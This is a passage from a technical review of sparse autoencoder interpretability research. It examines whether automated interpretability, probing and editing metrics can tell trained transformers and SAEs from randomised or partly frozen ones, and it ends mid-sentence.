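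Heap and colleagues presented the revised paper at ICLR 2026 as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. The new title makes a claim about the metrics rather than the SAEs. In the abstract, they report that scores are similar "in many settings" and that high average scores do not guarantee that an SAE has recovered features that matter to the model's computation. They call the usual metrics "useful but insufficient proxies" and recommend routine comparisons with randomised models, as well as measures of how abstract the latents are.

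The experiments support the new title's claim much better than the original title's, because they compared the metrics directly and found similar scores. If anything, the new title is still a little too broad, since the scores differ in the smallest models and the result holds only in "many settings", according to the abstract. But a metric that separates trained from randomised models only sometimes, and by an uncertain margin, is not much use for judging whether a particular latent came from training.

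### Replications and other measures

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues made a similar comparison between Pythia-1B and a randomly initialised version of it. The trained model's SAEs had slightly higher auto-interpretability scores. The difference was much clearer on most of the supervised measures, which use labelled data:

| Measure | What it tests | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-interpretability | whether a description predicts a latent's activity | trained, slightly |
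| Sparse probing | whether a few latents reveal a labelled concept | trained, clearly |
| Spurious correlation removal | whether removing a few latents stops a classifier from using a misleading cue | trained, clearly |
| Targeted probe perturbation | whether removing latents for one concept leaves classifiers for other concepts intact | randomised |

Karvonen and colleagues warn that they designed these measures to compare SAEs on the same model. Even without an SAE, a linear probe on the full stream was 94% accurate for the trained model and 84% for the randomised one, so the trained model's SAEs had more accessible information to work with. Some of their advantage in sparse probing must come from the stream rather than the dictionary.

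The 84% score is high for an untrained network, so many of the concepts in such tests must be easy to detect from the words themselves. The reversed result for targeted probe perturbation may have a similar cause, since removing a latent that activates on one word should affect few concepts other than those associated with that word. A measure can therefore separate trained from randomised models and still give the randomised one the better score, so researchers need to check what leads to a high score.

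*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a measure on which the trained models consistently scored better. It concerns the Jacobian between two dictionaries, one for an MLP's inputs and one for its outputs. The Jacobian is a table of how much each output latent changes when each input latent changes slightly. If most entries are close to zero, each output latent depends on only a few input latents, which makes the MLP's computation easier to follow.

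The Jacobians were always substantially sparser for trained models than for models with re-randomised weights, both with ordinary SAEs and with Jacobian SAEs, a variant trained to produce sparse Jacobians. Jacobian SAEs also improved sparsity by a much larger relative amount on the trained models, which suggests that they use structure created by training. Their auto-interpretability scores were very similar to those of ordinary SAEs, so the scores did not reflect this improvement. However, the result concerns MLPs and does not show that an individual residual stream latent came from training.

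*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), a later replication using GPT-2 instead of Pythia, trained SAEs of the same design on the ordinary model and on a randomly initialised one. It found that latents from the random model could also get high detection scores, but they did not reappear when the SAE was retrained from a different seed. It therefore proposes testing stability across seeds in addition to using the scores.

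The instability is surprising if most latents in a randomised model follow single tokens, because two SAEs should then learn latents for many of the same tokens. Dictionary size could explain it, since GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and the SAEs in the study's main experiments had 16,384 latents. Two SAEs might therefore learn latents for different tokens, or combine tokens in different ways. Heap and colleagues' dictionaries for Pythia-6.9B have about five times as many latents as the model has tokens, so repeating the seed test on them would show whether single-token latents become stable when a dictionary has enough latents for every token.

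## Why dictionaries find readable features in random networks

Descriptions fitted the SAE latents of randomised Pythia models about as well as those of trained ones. Probably much of the reason is that a random network leaves each token's identity easy to read from the residual stream, so an SAE can assign latents to single tokens, and a latent that activates on one token is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found evidence for this in how the latents' activations were distributed over tokens. They also considered a more general explanation, that random layers preserve the sparse structure of their input or even add to it.

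### How a token's identity survives random layers

The architecture explains why token identity survives. Because each block adds its output to the stream (an arrangement called a skip connection), the vector at a position with token t is the token's embedding plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. The embedding is the same wherever the token occurs (except in the noise control). The block outputs vary with context, but they depend on the token too, because even a random MLP is a fixed function that gives the same output for the same input. Random attention brings in other tokens, but nothing has taught it which ones matter. The stream vector can therefore be written as

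x = c(t) + r,

where c(t) is the average over all occurrences of the token and r is what the context adds in one particular place. If r is small compared with the distances between the averages, the activations form one cluster per token.

An SAE can point a latent at one of these clusters and set its threshold high enough that no other cluster activates it. Training rewards this because a single active latent then reconstructs much of the vector. Suppose the averages have length 1 and point in random directions. A latent aligned with one token's average has a dot product of 1 with it, while the largest dot product with any of 50,000 others is only about 0.19 in 512 dimensions and 0.07 in 4,096. A threshold of 0.5 separates them even if the context adds a fair amount of noise.

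The control fits this account. Its tokens have no consistent vectors, so no clusters can form around them, and its descriptions scored at chance.

Dictionary size might also explain why the gap between trained and randomised models narrows as models grow. The SAEs for Pythia-70M had 32,768 latents for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, too few for one per token, while those for Pythia-6.9B had about five latents per token. In the smaller model, some tokens would have to share a latent or have none, which could make the latents harder to describe. This is a conjecture that Heap and colleagues do not propose.

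The checks on dictionary size are weak evidence against this explanation. On Pythia-160M, the trained and randomised versions kept their relative order with dictionaries both smaller and larger than the vocabulary, although the size of the gap could have changed. On Pythia-1B, a far smaller dictionary scored about the same. The width of the stream may matter more than the number of latents, because random token vectors overlap less in a wider stream.

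A large dictionary also does not guarantee one latent per token. Llama described one latent from the fully randomised Pythia-6.9B as a set of nouns "including core, literature, meals, and fog". Each SAE keeps 32 latents active at every position, so it can build one token's vector from several latents and reuse some of them for unrelated tokens.

### Measuring how tied a latent is to particular tokens

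To test whether the latents differed in kind, Heap and colleagues computed a token entropy for each one. They took the passages that most strongly activated a latent and added up its activation on each token in the vocabulary. If pₜ is the share of the total that falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ.

A latent active on only one token has p = 1 for that token and an entropy of 0 bits. If its activation is divided equally among eight tokens, each has p = 1/8 and the entropy is 8 × (1/8) × 3 = 3 bits. Entropy also depends on how strongly the latent activates on each token. If 93% of its activation is on one token and 1% is on each of seven others, the entropy is only about 0.56 bits.

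Entropy rose with depth in the trained models. In the randomised models, it tended to be lower than in either the trained models or the control, and did not rise in the same way. The control had high entropy at every depth, as expected.

The 16 latents per version that Heap and colleagues print for Pythia-6.9B show the same pattern. Their entropies seem to be on a normalised scale instead of in bits, since even control latents that are active on many unrelated tokens have values of only about 0.4 to 0.65. The averages are:

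| Version | Layers 0 to 12 | Layers 16 to 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Re-randomised, keeping embeddings | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Control | 0.56 | 0.52 |

In the early layers, the trained model's latents are about as tied to particular tokens as the randomised model's. In later layers the two models differ, and the trained model's latents are spread across tokens almost as widely as the control's. Many of them still have accurate descriptions, unlike the control's.

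### What the latents respond to

In layer 20 of the fully randomised Pythia-6.9B, one latent is active on "Stark" in the city name Starkville, the company name Stark Raving Solutions and the film character Tony Stark. The passages share only the token, but Llama described the latent as nouns for people or things "possessing or having authority over something". In layer 24 of the model that kept its trained embeddings, a latent is active on "tasks" in passages about cryptocurrency rewards and mitochondria, and its description covers responsibilities and jobs in general. A latent from the step-0 model is active on "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical simulators and shoes.

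These descriptions are too broad and make the latents look more abstract than they are. Someone who read only the descriptions could conclude that a random network represents authority or professional duties, but reading the passages quickly corrects this impression.

The description of a latent from layer 8 of the trained model mentions economic concepts, growth and business. The latent is active on "Development" in "Economic Development", and in one passage also on "Authority" in "Economic Development Authority". It seems to depend on the phrase rather than a single token, which requires information from earlier positions. But all three printed passages contain "Economic Development", so the description may be too broad here as well.

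A better example of breadth is a trained latent from layer 20 that is active on parts of the surnames Dunham, Jolie and Colman. Its description, "initial or partial segments of personal names, specifically surnames", scored 0.90, and its entropy was 0.64. Heap and colleagues found latents with both high entropy and high scores only in the trained model. In the randomised models, latents that were active on more kinds of token generally had less accurate descriptions. In the control, entropy was always high, scores were low, and the two were unrelated.

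The printed latents are consistent with this. In a straight-line fit, the score falls by about 0.09 for each 0.1 rise in entropy in the randomised model that kept its embeddings, but by only about 0.03 in the trained model. These slopes are rough because each group has 16 latents, but they suggest that breadth reduces readability much less when training has given the different tokens something in common.

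### Breadth is not the same as abstraction

Heap and colleagues acknowledge that token entropy does not measure abstraction directly. A latent can have high entropy and still respond to something superficial. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* includes a GPT-2 latent for words starting with the letter L. Many different tokens start with L, so the latent's entropy could be high even though the pattern concerns only spelling.

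Token entropy can also make a context-dependent latent look simple. The protein latents that respond to glycine only in collagen repeats depend on the surrounding sequence, but they have zero token entropy because they are active on only one amino acid. Latents that respond to glycine everywhere also have zero token entropy, so the measure can't distinguish the two groups.

The wording of descriptions can reveal differences that entropy does not. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compared stable latents of a trained GPT-2, which reappeared in at least 95% of SAEs trained from other seeds, with unstable ones, which reappeared in at most 5%. Both groups contained latents of low and high entropy, but their content differed. Among latents with reasonably accurate descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while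 "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. Given 50 labelled descriptions of each kind, GPT-5 classified 100 new ones as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy.

The same test could compare trained and randomised models. If a language model could tell their feature descriptions apart when the scores were equal, the descriptions would contain evidence that the scores don't capture. The overly broad descriptions of "Stark" and "tasks" would make this harder, so it would be better to show the language model the activating passages as well.

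### What equal averages can hide

The commenter in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* who noticed the single-token latents used them to explain the similar scores. A randomised model's latents are easier to describe, so its average score can match a trained model's even if the trained model's latents are more interesting.

The printed latents from Pythia-6.9B show how this can happen. The next table divides them at an entropy of 0.2 and gives the average fuzzing score of each group:

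| Version | Entropy below 0.2 | Entropy above 0.2 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.94 (6 latents) | 0.80 (10 latents) | 0.85 |
| Re-randomised, keeping embeddings | 0.90 (13 latents) | 0.69 (3 latents) | 0.87 |

The trained model scores higher in both groups but slightly lower overall, because more of its latents are in the group that is harder to describe. The samples are too small to establish the lead within each group, and that lead nearly disappears with a cutoff of 0.1. But they show how an average can depend as much on the mix of latents as on how well descriptions fit latents of the same kind. The same effect gave Bricken and colleagues' shuffled one-layer model its higher median.

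Heap and colleagues largely accept this explanation but do not see it as a reason to dismiss the comparison. They write that averages obscure the differences between the two kinds of SAE, and that only transformers trained on natural language produce the more complex semantic features. The objection explains why the scores are similar, and that explanation is also a good reason not to rely on the scores.

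The commenter also gave the example of a latent that tracks a token's position in the text, which a randomised model's dictionary should lack. This is plausible for a latent that marks positions precisely, but less certain for one that marks them only roughly. The average of n unrelated vectors gets shorter roughly as 1/√n, so random attention over a growing context could leave some trace of position in the stream. It would take an experiment to find out whether an SAE would learn a latent for that trace.

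### Sparse structure that random layers preserve

Token identity is a special case of a more general argument. Suppose that a few active features produce each activation vector:

x = Dz + ε.

Here z is a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero. The columns of D are the features' directions, and ε is a little noise. If z has more entries than x, the features are in superposition. Multiplying by any matrix W gives

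Wx = (WD)z + Wε.

The same features in z are active with the same strengths, and only their directions and the noise have changed. Even if W is untrained, an SAE trained on Wx can be used to look for the columns of WD, just as one trained on x can be used to look for the columns of D, provided that W does not push the columns too close together or amplify the noise too much.

In the single-token case, z has one entry per token, and exactly one entry is 1. D is then the embedding matrix, and each token's vector moves to a new position without mixing with the others. If related tokens share parts of their embeddings, those parts can also survive. This could explain why Marks, Mueller and Bau found latents for groups such as "make", "makes" and "making" when they kept the trained embeddings.

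An MLP also contains a nonlinearity, so the matrix argument does not cover it completely. But if a ReLU MLP has no bias terms, multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number:

F(ax) = aF(x) for a > 0.

When a feature is active alone, varying its strength traces a ray from the origin, and the MLP, F, maps this ray to another ray. Combinations of features are less predictable because F(x + y) generally differs from F(x) + F(y). This matters less when fewer features are active at once.

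Heap and colleagues illustrated the effect with three sparse features squeezed into two dimensions. When plotted, the data formed one arm for each feature. After the points passed through a random two-layer MLP, the arms were still visible and had fewer points between them. This suggested that a random network might make its input look sparser.

### Can random layers add sparsity?

They tested this on synthetic data with 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time on average. They passed the data through a random MLP with 1,024 hidden units and trained separate SAEs on its inputs and outputs. For comparison, they did the same with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and spread but no underlying features.

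On the inputs, an SAE can be judged by whether it recovers the known directions. The outputs have no known true directions, so Heap and colleagues looked at how sparse the latents could be for a given explained variance. In this sense, one dataset is sparser than another if an SAE can reconstruct it equally well with less latent activity.

Before the MLP, the data with real features were much sparser than the noise, but afterwards they were only slightly sparser. A random MLP's outputs therefore seem to be fairly sparse even when the input contains no features. If so, the SAE's ability to reconstruct those outputs with few active latents is not evidence that the original data had sparse features.

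Heap and colleagues repeated the test with GloVe vectors, an older kind of word embedding built from counts of which words occur together. These vectors were easier to reconstruct sparsely than matching noise, but by a smaller margin than the synthetic data. Passing either the vectors or the noise through a random MLP again made sparse reconstruction easier. These runs used only one random seed, compared with ten for the synthetic data.

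The experiments show that both preservation and amplification are possible, but Heap and colleagues do not determine which matters more in randomised transformers. The toy MLP has no skip connection, so its output replaces the input. In a transformer, the MLP's output is added to a residual stream that still contains the embedding, which should favour preservation.

The control is a further reason to doubt that amplification explains the readable latents. Heap and colleagues expected Gaussian activations to become sparser, and so easier to reconstruct, as they passed through more layers, but in the control, reconstruction errors tended to grow with depth. The control's layers have trained weights, so it doesn't directly test random ones. Added sparsity could still help explain why SAEs reconstruct randomised models well, but the high description scores require some link between the latents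 and the tokens.

### Is preserving a token worth interpreting?

Heap and colleagues mention a possible defence of SAEs on random networks. Preserving or amplifying the sparse structure of an input is a basic form of computation, and an SAE that finds single-token latents may be describing that computation faithfully. On this view, the latent is accurate because it tracks a token identity that is present in the stream.

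Another participant in the forum discussion was unsurprised that SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model. In a random network, a single-token latent can be both, since the model's activations contain a feature of the data. But it is a mistake to treat the latent as evidence that the layers computed something, because anyone can read the token from the input without an SAE or a model.

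In a trained model, single-token latents can still help researchers trace how later layers might use a token's identity, for example to copy a name or recognise a phrase. The existence of such a latent does not show that later layers use this information, because the skip connections would carry the token forward anyway. Removing the latent and measuring the effect on the model's predictions would be a better test. In a randomised model, removing it would also change the output, but the change would be meaningless because the output was already arbitrary.

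### What random layers can compute with trained embeddings

Random layers can do more than pass tokens along if their inputs suit them. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze a transformer's layers at their random starting values and trained only the token and position embeddings and the final matrix that produces the output scores. They tested two-layer models with a 1,024-dimensional stream on four tasks:

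- adding two numbers and giving the remainder after division by 199
- finding a marker earlier in a sequence and returning the value that followed it
- adding two ten-digit numbers
- judging whether a string of parentheses is balanced

The median test accuracies over ten runs were as follows:

| Task | Embeddings and final matrix trained | Only final matrix trained | Whole model trained |
|---|---|---|---|
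| Addition with remainder | 100% | 0.4% | 100% |
| Finding a marked value | 100% | 17.7% | 100% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 27.3% | 100% |
| Balanced parentheses | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |

With trained embeddings, the random models also developed some familiar internal patterns. In the marker task, their attention resembled that of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. In the remainder task, the number embeddings formed circles, as they do in fully trained models.

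The column in which only the final matrix is trained is more relevant to SAEs on fully randomised transformers, because everything before the output is untrained. In this setting, a linear readout of the stream fails on most of the tasks, and on modular addition it does no better than guessing among 199 answers. So although the random layers are capable of the computation, with ordinary random embeddings a linear readout can't recover the result, and an SAE latent probably can't either.

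Zhong and Andreas attribute the success of trained embeddings to what they call subspace selection, in which the embeddings steer the activations into a few dimensions where the random layers already happen to do something useful. This limits what such models can do. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the embeddings of a 512-dimensional random transformer to imitate smaller networks, the error rose sharply as the target grew from 12 to 16 and then 32 dimensions. Random models also stored fewer arbitrary facts, at 0.4 bits per trained parameter compared with 2.9 for fully trained models.

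Results on language were in between. On simple children's stories, a random transformer with a 512-dimensional stream and about 10 million trained parameters reached a loss of 2.64. This was about the same as a fully trained model with a 32-dimensional stream and 0.7 million parameters, but far worse than the 1.35 of the best fully trained models. The random transformer wrote mostly grammatical sentences that made little sense together. Adding more random layers did not help.

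These results do not mean that the randomised Pythia models were doing arithmetic or grammar. Heap and colleagues never trained embeddings to suit the random layers. Even the trained embeddings used in one version came from a model with different layers, so there is no reason to expect them to select a useful subspace in the random layers.

Zhong and Andreas suggest trying feature dictionaries and automatic descriptions on their models. This would separate whether the layers have learned anything from whether the network computes anything useful, which the Pythia comparison changes together. For example, in a random transformer that adds ten-digit numbers correctly, a researcher could check whether an SAE finds latents for carrying a digit or only for the digits themselves.

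## Dictionaries with random components held fixed

Heap and colleagues randomised the transformer and trained the whole SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, posted in February 2026 and later revised, Anton Korznikov, Andrey Galichin and colleagues instead used a trained language model and held part of the SAE at random values. If SAEs do well because they learn the model's features, an SAE that can't learn its directions, or can't learn when its latents are active, should do much worse. According to the abstract, these restricted SAEs match fully trained ones in interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. The detailed results support a weaker claim, because no single restricted SAE comes close to the fully trained ones on every measure, and even a dictionary that does nothing scores about 0.5 on editing.

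### Three ways to restrict an SAE

Each of the three baselines restricts either the encoder vectors or the decoder vectors of the SAE:

- In the Frozen Decoder, the decoder vectors keep their random starting directions and the encoder trains as usual. A latent can learn when to be active, but not what to add.
- In the Frozen Encoder, the encoder vectors keep their random starting values. A latent can learn its threshold and what to add, but it always responds to the same random direction.
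- In the Soft-Frozen Decoder, the encoder trains as usual and the decoder vectors can move a limited distance. If the cosine between a vector and its starting direction would fall below 0.8, a projection brings it back to that limit.

All three use a trained model's activations, so a high score for them suggests only that the score does not depend much on the part of the SAE that stayed random.

Cunningham and colleagues' work on the residual stream did not include a control using random directions with thresholds high enough to make them rarely active. The Frozen Encoder also comes close to this control. At any time, 160 of its 73,728 latents are active, so the average latent is active on about 0.2% of tokens.

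Korznikov and colleagues drew the starting vectors in two ways. "Iso" vectors are equally likely to point in any direction. "Cov" vectors come from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as the real activations, rescaled to length 1, so they tend to point in directions where the activations vary a lot. A cov dictionary is therefore only partly random, because it uses the activations' covariance, as PCA does. The main comparisons use the version that worked better for each baseline, which was cov for the Frozen Decoder and iso for the other two.

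The team trained ordinary ReLU, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so the number of active latents can vary between tokens. Most of the experiments used the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. The team repeated them at layer 19 of Gemma and at layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers. An expansion factor of 32 gave 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. Each SAE trained on 500 million tokens of OpenWebText, with the same data order and settings. Training took about 12 hours per SAE on one GPU. The target L0 ranged from 80 to 320, and the most detailed results are for 160.

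### Editing one fact at a time

Three of the team's four measures were already widely used for SAEs: explained variance, auto-interpretability and sparse probing. The fourth, causal editing, comes from *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a dataset for testing whether a method can change one fact about something without changing the others. It contains prompts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each city, for example, has a country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. Some of these are harder to separate than others, since a city's country determines its continent.

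Karvonen and colleagues adapted the test to SAEs. Suppose the aim is to make the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that people in Paris speak French. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt about Paris and one about Tokyo, and encode the two city tokens with the SAE.
2. Train a binary mask that selects which latents to transfer for the attribute "country".
3. Give the selected latents on "Paris" the values they have on "Tokyo", decode them, and put the result into the residual stream.
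4. Let the model complete prompts about the country of Paris and about its other attributes.

The Cause score is the share of edits after which the model gives the new value, here "Japan". The Isolation score is the share of prompts about other attributes on which the model still gives the old value, averaged over those attributes. The overall score is

Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Isolation).

Huang and colleagues generally restrict the test to prompts that the model answers correctly before any edit. They also warn that a perfect score may be impossible, because a model may not store two attributes separately.

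### No baseline matches on everything

The results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma, with an L0 of 160, are as follows:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder, iso | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder, cov | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
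| Frozen Decoder, iso | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.562 |
| Frozen Encoder, iso | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| Frozen Encoder, cov | 0.112 | 0.609 | 0.682 | 0.400 |

The fully trained SAE is a reasonable standard. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the same benchmark on a Gemma Scope SAE of similar size at the same layer. The Gemma Scope SAE scored 0.722 and 0.852 in probing and 0.706 in editing, so the baselines did not come close merely because the fully trained SAE was unusually bad.

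The abstract compares baseline scores of 0.69 in probing and 0.73 in editing with 0.72 for trained dictionaries on both measures, but the two baseline scores come from different baselines. The Frozen Decoder scored 0.69 in probing but only 0.554 in editing, while the Soft-Frozen Decoder scored 0.73 in editing but only 0.659 in probing. Taking the best baseline for each measure is a legitimate way to test the measure, because it shows that some dictionary with random parts can score well on it. However, a reader of the abstract could easily conclude that a single random dictionary performs like a trained one on both measures, which neither of these baselines does.

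The probing figure also uses a single latent per concept. With five latents, the trained SAE's lead grows from 0.029 to 0.052 over the best baseline and from 0.062 to 0.126 over the Soft-Frozen Decoder. For JumpReLU, the iso Frozen Decoder nearly matches the trained SAE with one latent (0.702 against 0.704) but scores well below it with five (0.771 against 0.843). Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge the larger gaps and suggest that the baselines' latents complement one another less well than the trained SAE's do.

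One-latent probing is also noisy. When Chanin ran it five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, the standard deviation was 0.009. He calculates that two single runs must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, compared with 0.012 for five latents. The one-latent gap between the trained SAE and the Frozen Decoder, 0.029, is below its threshold, while the five-latent gap, 0.052, is far above its own. Differences between training runs would add more noise. Chanin also compared four similar SAEs on one-latent probing, and a different one scored highest with each of three training seeds. A near-tie between a trained SAE and a restricted one means little if the measure can't rank trained SAEs consistently.

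The revised paper uses t-tests to compare each baseline with its fully trained counterpart. With five versions of the baselines, two SAE types and three layers, there are 30 comparisons for each measure. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, 21 on probing and 20 on editing. These counts somewhat understate how well the baselines did, because 12 of the 30 comparisons involve the initialisation that the team left out of its main results. The Soft-Frozen Decoder did better than the other baselines, and on Llama it was significantly worse than the trained SAE only in explained variance. But a non-significant difference may still be real, and single-latent probing scores varied so much that the tests could miss a gap of several hundredths.

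### Which part of the SAE each measure uses

Sparse probing and auto-interpretability use a latent's activations, not its decoder vector, so an SAE with a frozen decoder can still learn what these two measures test. The decoder does affect the activations indirectly, because training favors activating a latent when its fixed direction improves the reconstruction. But the encoder can learn to activate a latent for a concept such as dates or sports teams if the latent's random direction happens to improve the reconstruction when that concept is present.

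For these two measures, the Frozen Encoder is the stricter test because it fixes the direction that each latent responds to, and it does much worse. With iso vectors, its one-latent probing score was 0.638, while Karvonen and colleagues measured about 0.65 for the raw coordinates of the stream at the same layer. So thousands of random directions with learned thresholds were no better for probing than the stream's 2,304 arbitrary coordinate axes.

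To measure auto-interpretability, Korznikov and colleagues sampled 200 latents from each SAE, excluding any active on fewer than one token in a million. They used a form of detection, in which GPT-4o-mini described each latent from up to 15 passages and then judged whether each of 100 new passages activated it. Half of the new passages did, and the score is the share of correct judgements, so chance is 0.5.

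The trained BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.90. The Soft-Frozen Decoder averaged 0.88 according to the main text and 0.87 according to the abstract. Either figure is very close to the trained SAE's score, even after subtracting chance. Only about 30% of the Frozen Encoder's latents scored above 0.7. The team calls this a modest fraction, but it is still more than one might expect from random directions. Some of the examples are quite abstract, such as words for kindness or expressions about future events and deadlines. However, these examples came from the baselines' highest-scoring latents, so they don't show what is typical.

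The team suggests that with tens of thousands of latents, some will align with any given concept by chance. That is a good explanation for the probing results, since the researcher picks the best latent from the whole dictionary, but it can't explain the auto-interpretability scores. The team sampled those latents at random, and a bigger dictionary does not make a random latent easier to describe. For the Soft-Frozen Decoder, the freely trained encoder is a more likely reason for its scores.

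Explained variance and editing depend on both the encoder and the decoder of the SAE. In editing, the transferred latents change the stream along their decoder vectors, so the Frozen Decoder is the stricter test. Its editing scores of 0.554 and 0.562 are the weakest of the baselines, except for the cov version of the Frozen Encoder, which is badly broken.

### Where each scale starts

A ratio such as 0.69 to 0.72 is hard to interpret without knowing the lowest score a useless dictionary would get. The probing tasks are yes-or-no questions with a chance level of 0.5, so the Frozen Decoder's share of the trained SAE's advantage over chance is

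(0.692 − 0.5) / (0.721 − 0.5) ≈ 87%.

The same calculation gives the figures below for the other measures, taking 0 as the floor for explained variance and 0.5 for editing:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-Frozen Decoder, iso | 92% | 72% | 64% | 104% |
| Frozen Decoder, cov | 67% | 87% | 85% | 25% |
| Frozen Decoder, iso | 50% | 76% | 77% | 28% |
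| Frozen Encoder, iso | 56% | 62% | 66% | 64% |
| Frozen Encoder, cov | 13% | 49% | 52% | below the floor |

Even 87% may be too high. If the floor for one-latent probing is the 0.65 scored by raw coordinates, the Frozen Decoder keeps only about 59% of the trained SAE's advantage, and the Soft-Frozen Decoder keeps about 13%. Small differences in the set-ups could change these percentages a lot, since the trained SAE's advantage over raw coordinates is only 0.07.

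For explained variance, zero is too low a floor, because a big random dictionary can reconstruct almost anything fairly well. A rough calculation shows why. For any given vector in 2,304 dimensions, the best match among 73,728 random directions has an expected cosine of about 0.09. Removing the vector's component in that direction removes 0.09², or about 0.8%, of its squared length. If we repeat the search on the remainder until we have used 160 directions, the share left over is about

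(1 − 0.09²)¹⁶⁰ ≈ 0.27.

Random directions could in principle account for about 73% of the variance in any data of this size, including pure noise. An SAE can't do such a search because its encoder has to choose all the latents at once, so the iso Frozen Decoder reached only 0.430. But much of what looks like successful reconstruction comes from having so many directions to choose from.

The trained SAE leaves 14.8% of the variance unexplained and the Soft-Frozen Decoder leaves 21.5%, which is 45% more error. Korznikov and colleagues describe the same gap as a 7.8% relative loss in explained variance. Both figures are correct, but the second makes the baseline look closer to the trained SAE. The Soft-Frozen Decoder does reconstruct about as well as a fully trained ReLU SAE, and it does as little damage to the model's predictions when its reconstruction replaces the stream.

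### A dictionary that edits nothing scores about 0.5

The editing score is the average of Cause and Isolation, and its floor is about 0.5. An edit that changes nothing scores 0 on Cause, because the model never outputs the new value, and 1 on Isolation, because its other answers stay correct. Replacing everything about Paris with Tokyo would also score about 0.5, because the model would output the new country but get all the other attributes wrong. In practice the floor can differ slightly from 0.5, because the model may miss some of the questions, and if two cities share a country, the unedited model already outputs the "new" answer.

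One of the Llama results confirms this. A JumpReLU Frozen Decoder with cov vectors had an explained variance of 0.000 and a probing accuracy of 0.500 with both one and five latents. Probably none of its latents were ever active, so a mask would have had nothing to transfer. Its editing score was still 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. We would expect a score of 0.485 if the model ran unedited, with Cause near 0 and Isolation near 0.97.

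The scale therefore starts at about 0.5, and on Llama the trained SAEs barely get off the bottom of it:

| Layer | Fully trained | Soft-Frozen Decoder | Other baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 12 | 0.720 to 0.722 | 0.728 to 0.739 | 0.400 to 0.641 |
| Gemma, layer 19 | 0.511 to 0.512 | 0.509 | 0.491 to 0.494 |
| Llama, layer 16 | 0.527 to 0.533 | 0.519 to 0.521 | 0.482 to 0.498 |

The ranges cover both BatchTopK and JumpReLU. At layer 19 of Gemma, the best baseline trails the trained SAE by only about 0.5%, but neither can edit much, probably because the model reads a city's attributes from its token in earlier layers. By layer 19, attention may already have copied information about the country to the end of the prompt, so changing the city token would have little effect. Results from these layers can't show whether a random dictionary is as good as a trained one, because the test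 hardly works for either.

Layer 12 is the only one of the three layers where the trained SAE edits well. Other work at this layer shows the two components of a score of about 0.7, Cause and Isolation. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trained SAEs on whitened activations, which have equal variance in every direction. One set averaged 0.698 for Cause and 0.736 for Isolation. Chanin measured a Cause score of 0.676 on the Gemma Scope SAE, which together with its overall score implies an Isolation score of 0.736. So these SAEs change the intended fact about two-thirds of the time and leave other facts unchanged slightly more often.

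The Frozen Decoder's overall score of 0.554 could come from very different behaviour. It might rarely change the intended fact and leave the others intact, with a Cause of 0.15 and an Isolation of 0.96, or it might change facts almost indiscriminately, picking out the intended one only slightly better than chance. Chanin's reruns show the same trade-off on a smaller scale. Across seeds, the standard deviation was 0.019 for Cause but only 0.001 for the overall score, so Isolation must have fallen by about as much as Cause rose.

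Korznikov and colleagues write that the Frozen Decoder does surprisingly well in editing, scoring 0.57 to 0.62 at the higher sparsity levels, and conclude that random directions are enough for effective edits. But at an L0 of 160, its gain over the floor is only about a quarter of the trained SAE's. Even that gain may come partly from the mask, which is trained on the editing task itself. About 160 latents are active on each city token at this L0, so training can search up to about 320 latents that differ between two cities for a combination that happens to change the country.

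The Soft-Frozen Decoder is the most serious challenge to trained SAEs in editing. It scored slightly higher than they did at layer 12, and up to 0.78 at an L0 of 320. The floor does not weaken this result. The result's implications depend on how random the Soft-Frozen vectors still are.

### How much a Soft-Frozen vector can learn

Korznikov and colleagues argue from geometry that these vectors can't represent the model's features. The directions within a cosine of 0.8 of a starting vector form a cap on the sphere of all directions. If the starting vector is random, the probability that its cap contains a given feature's direction is at most

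exp(−n τ² / 2),

where n is the number of dimensions and τ is the limit on the cosine. With n = 2,304 and τ = 0.8, this is about 10⁻³²⁰. Even with 73,728 caps, the probability that any of them contains the feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. The team concludes that the baseline must work by making "vanishingly small adjustments" to directions that stay essentially random.

The bound is correct, but it only rules out a perfect match. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its start s can be written as

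v = 0.8 s + 0.6 u,

where u is any unit vector orthogonal to s. If a feature f is orthogonal to s, training can set u equal to f, and the cosine between v and f is then 0.6. Starting from the best of the 73,728 random vectors, which has a cosine of about 0.09 with f, training can reach

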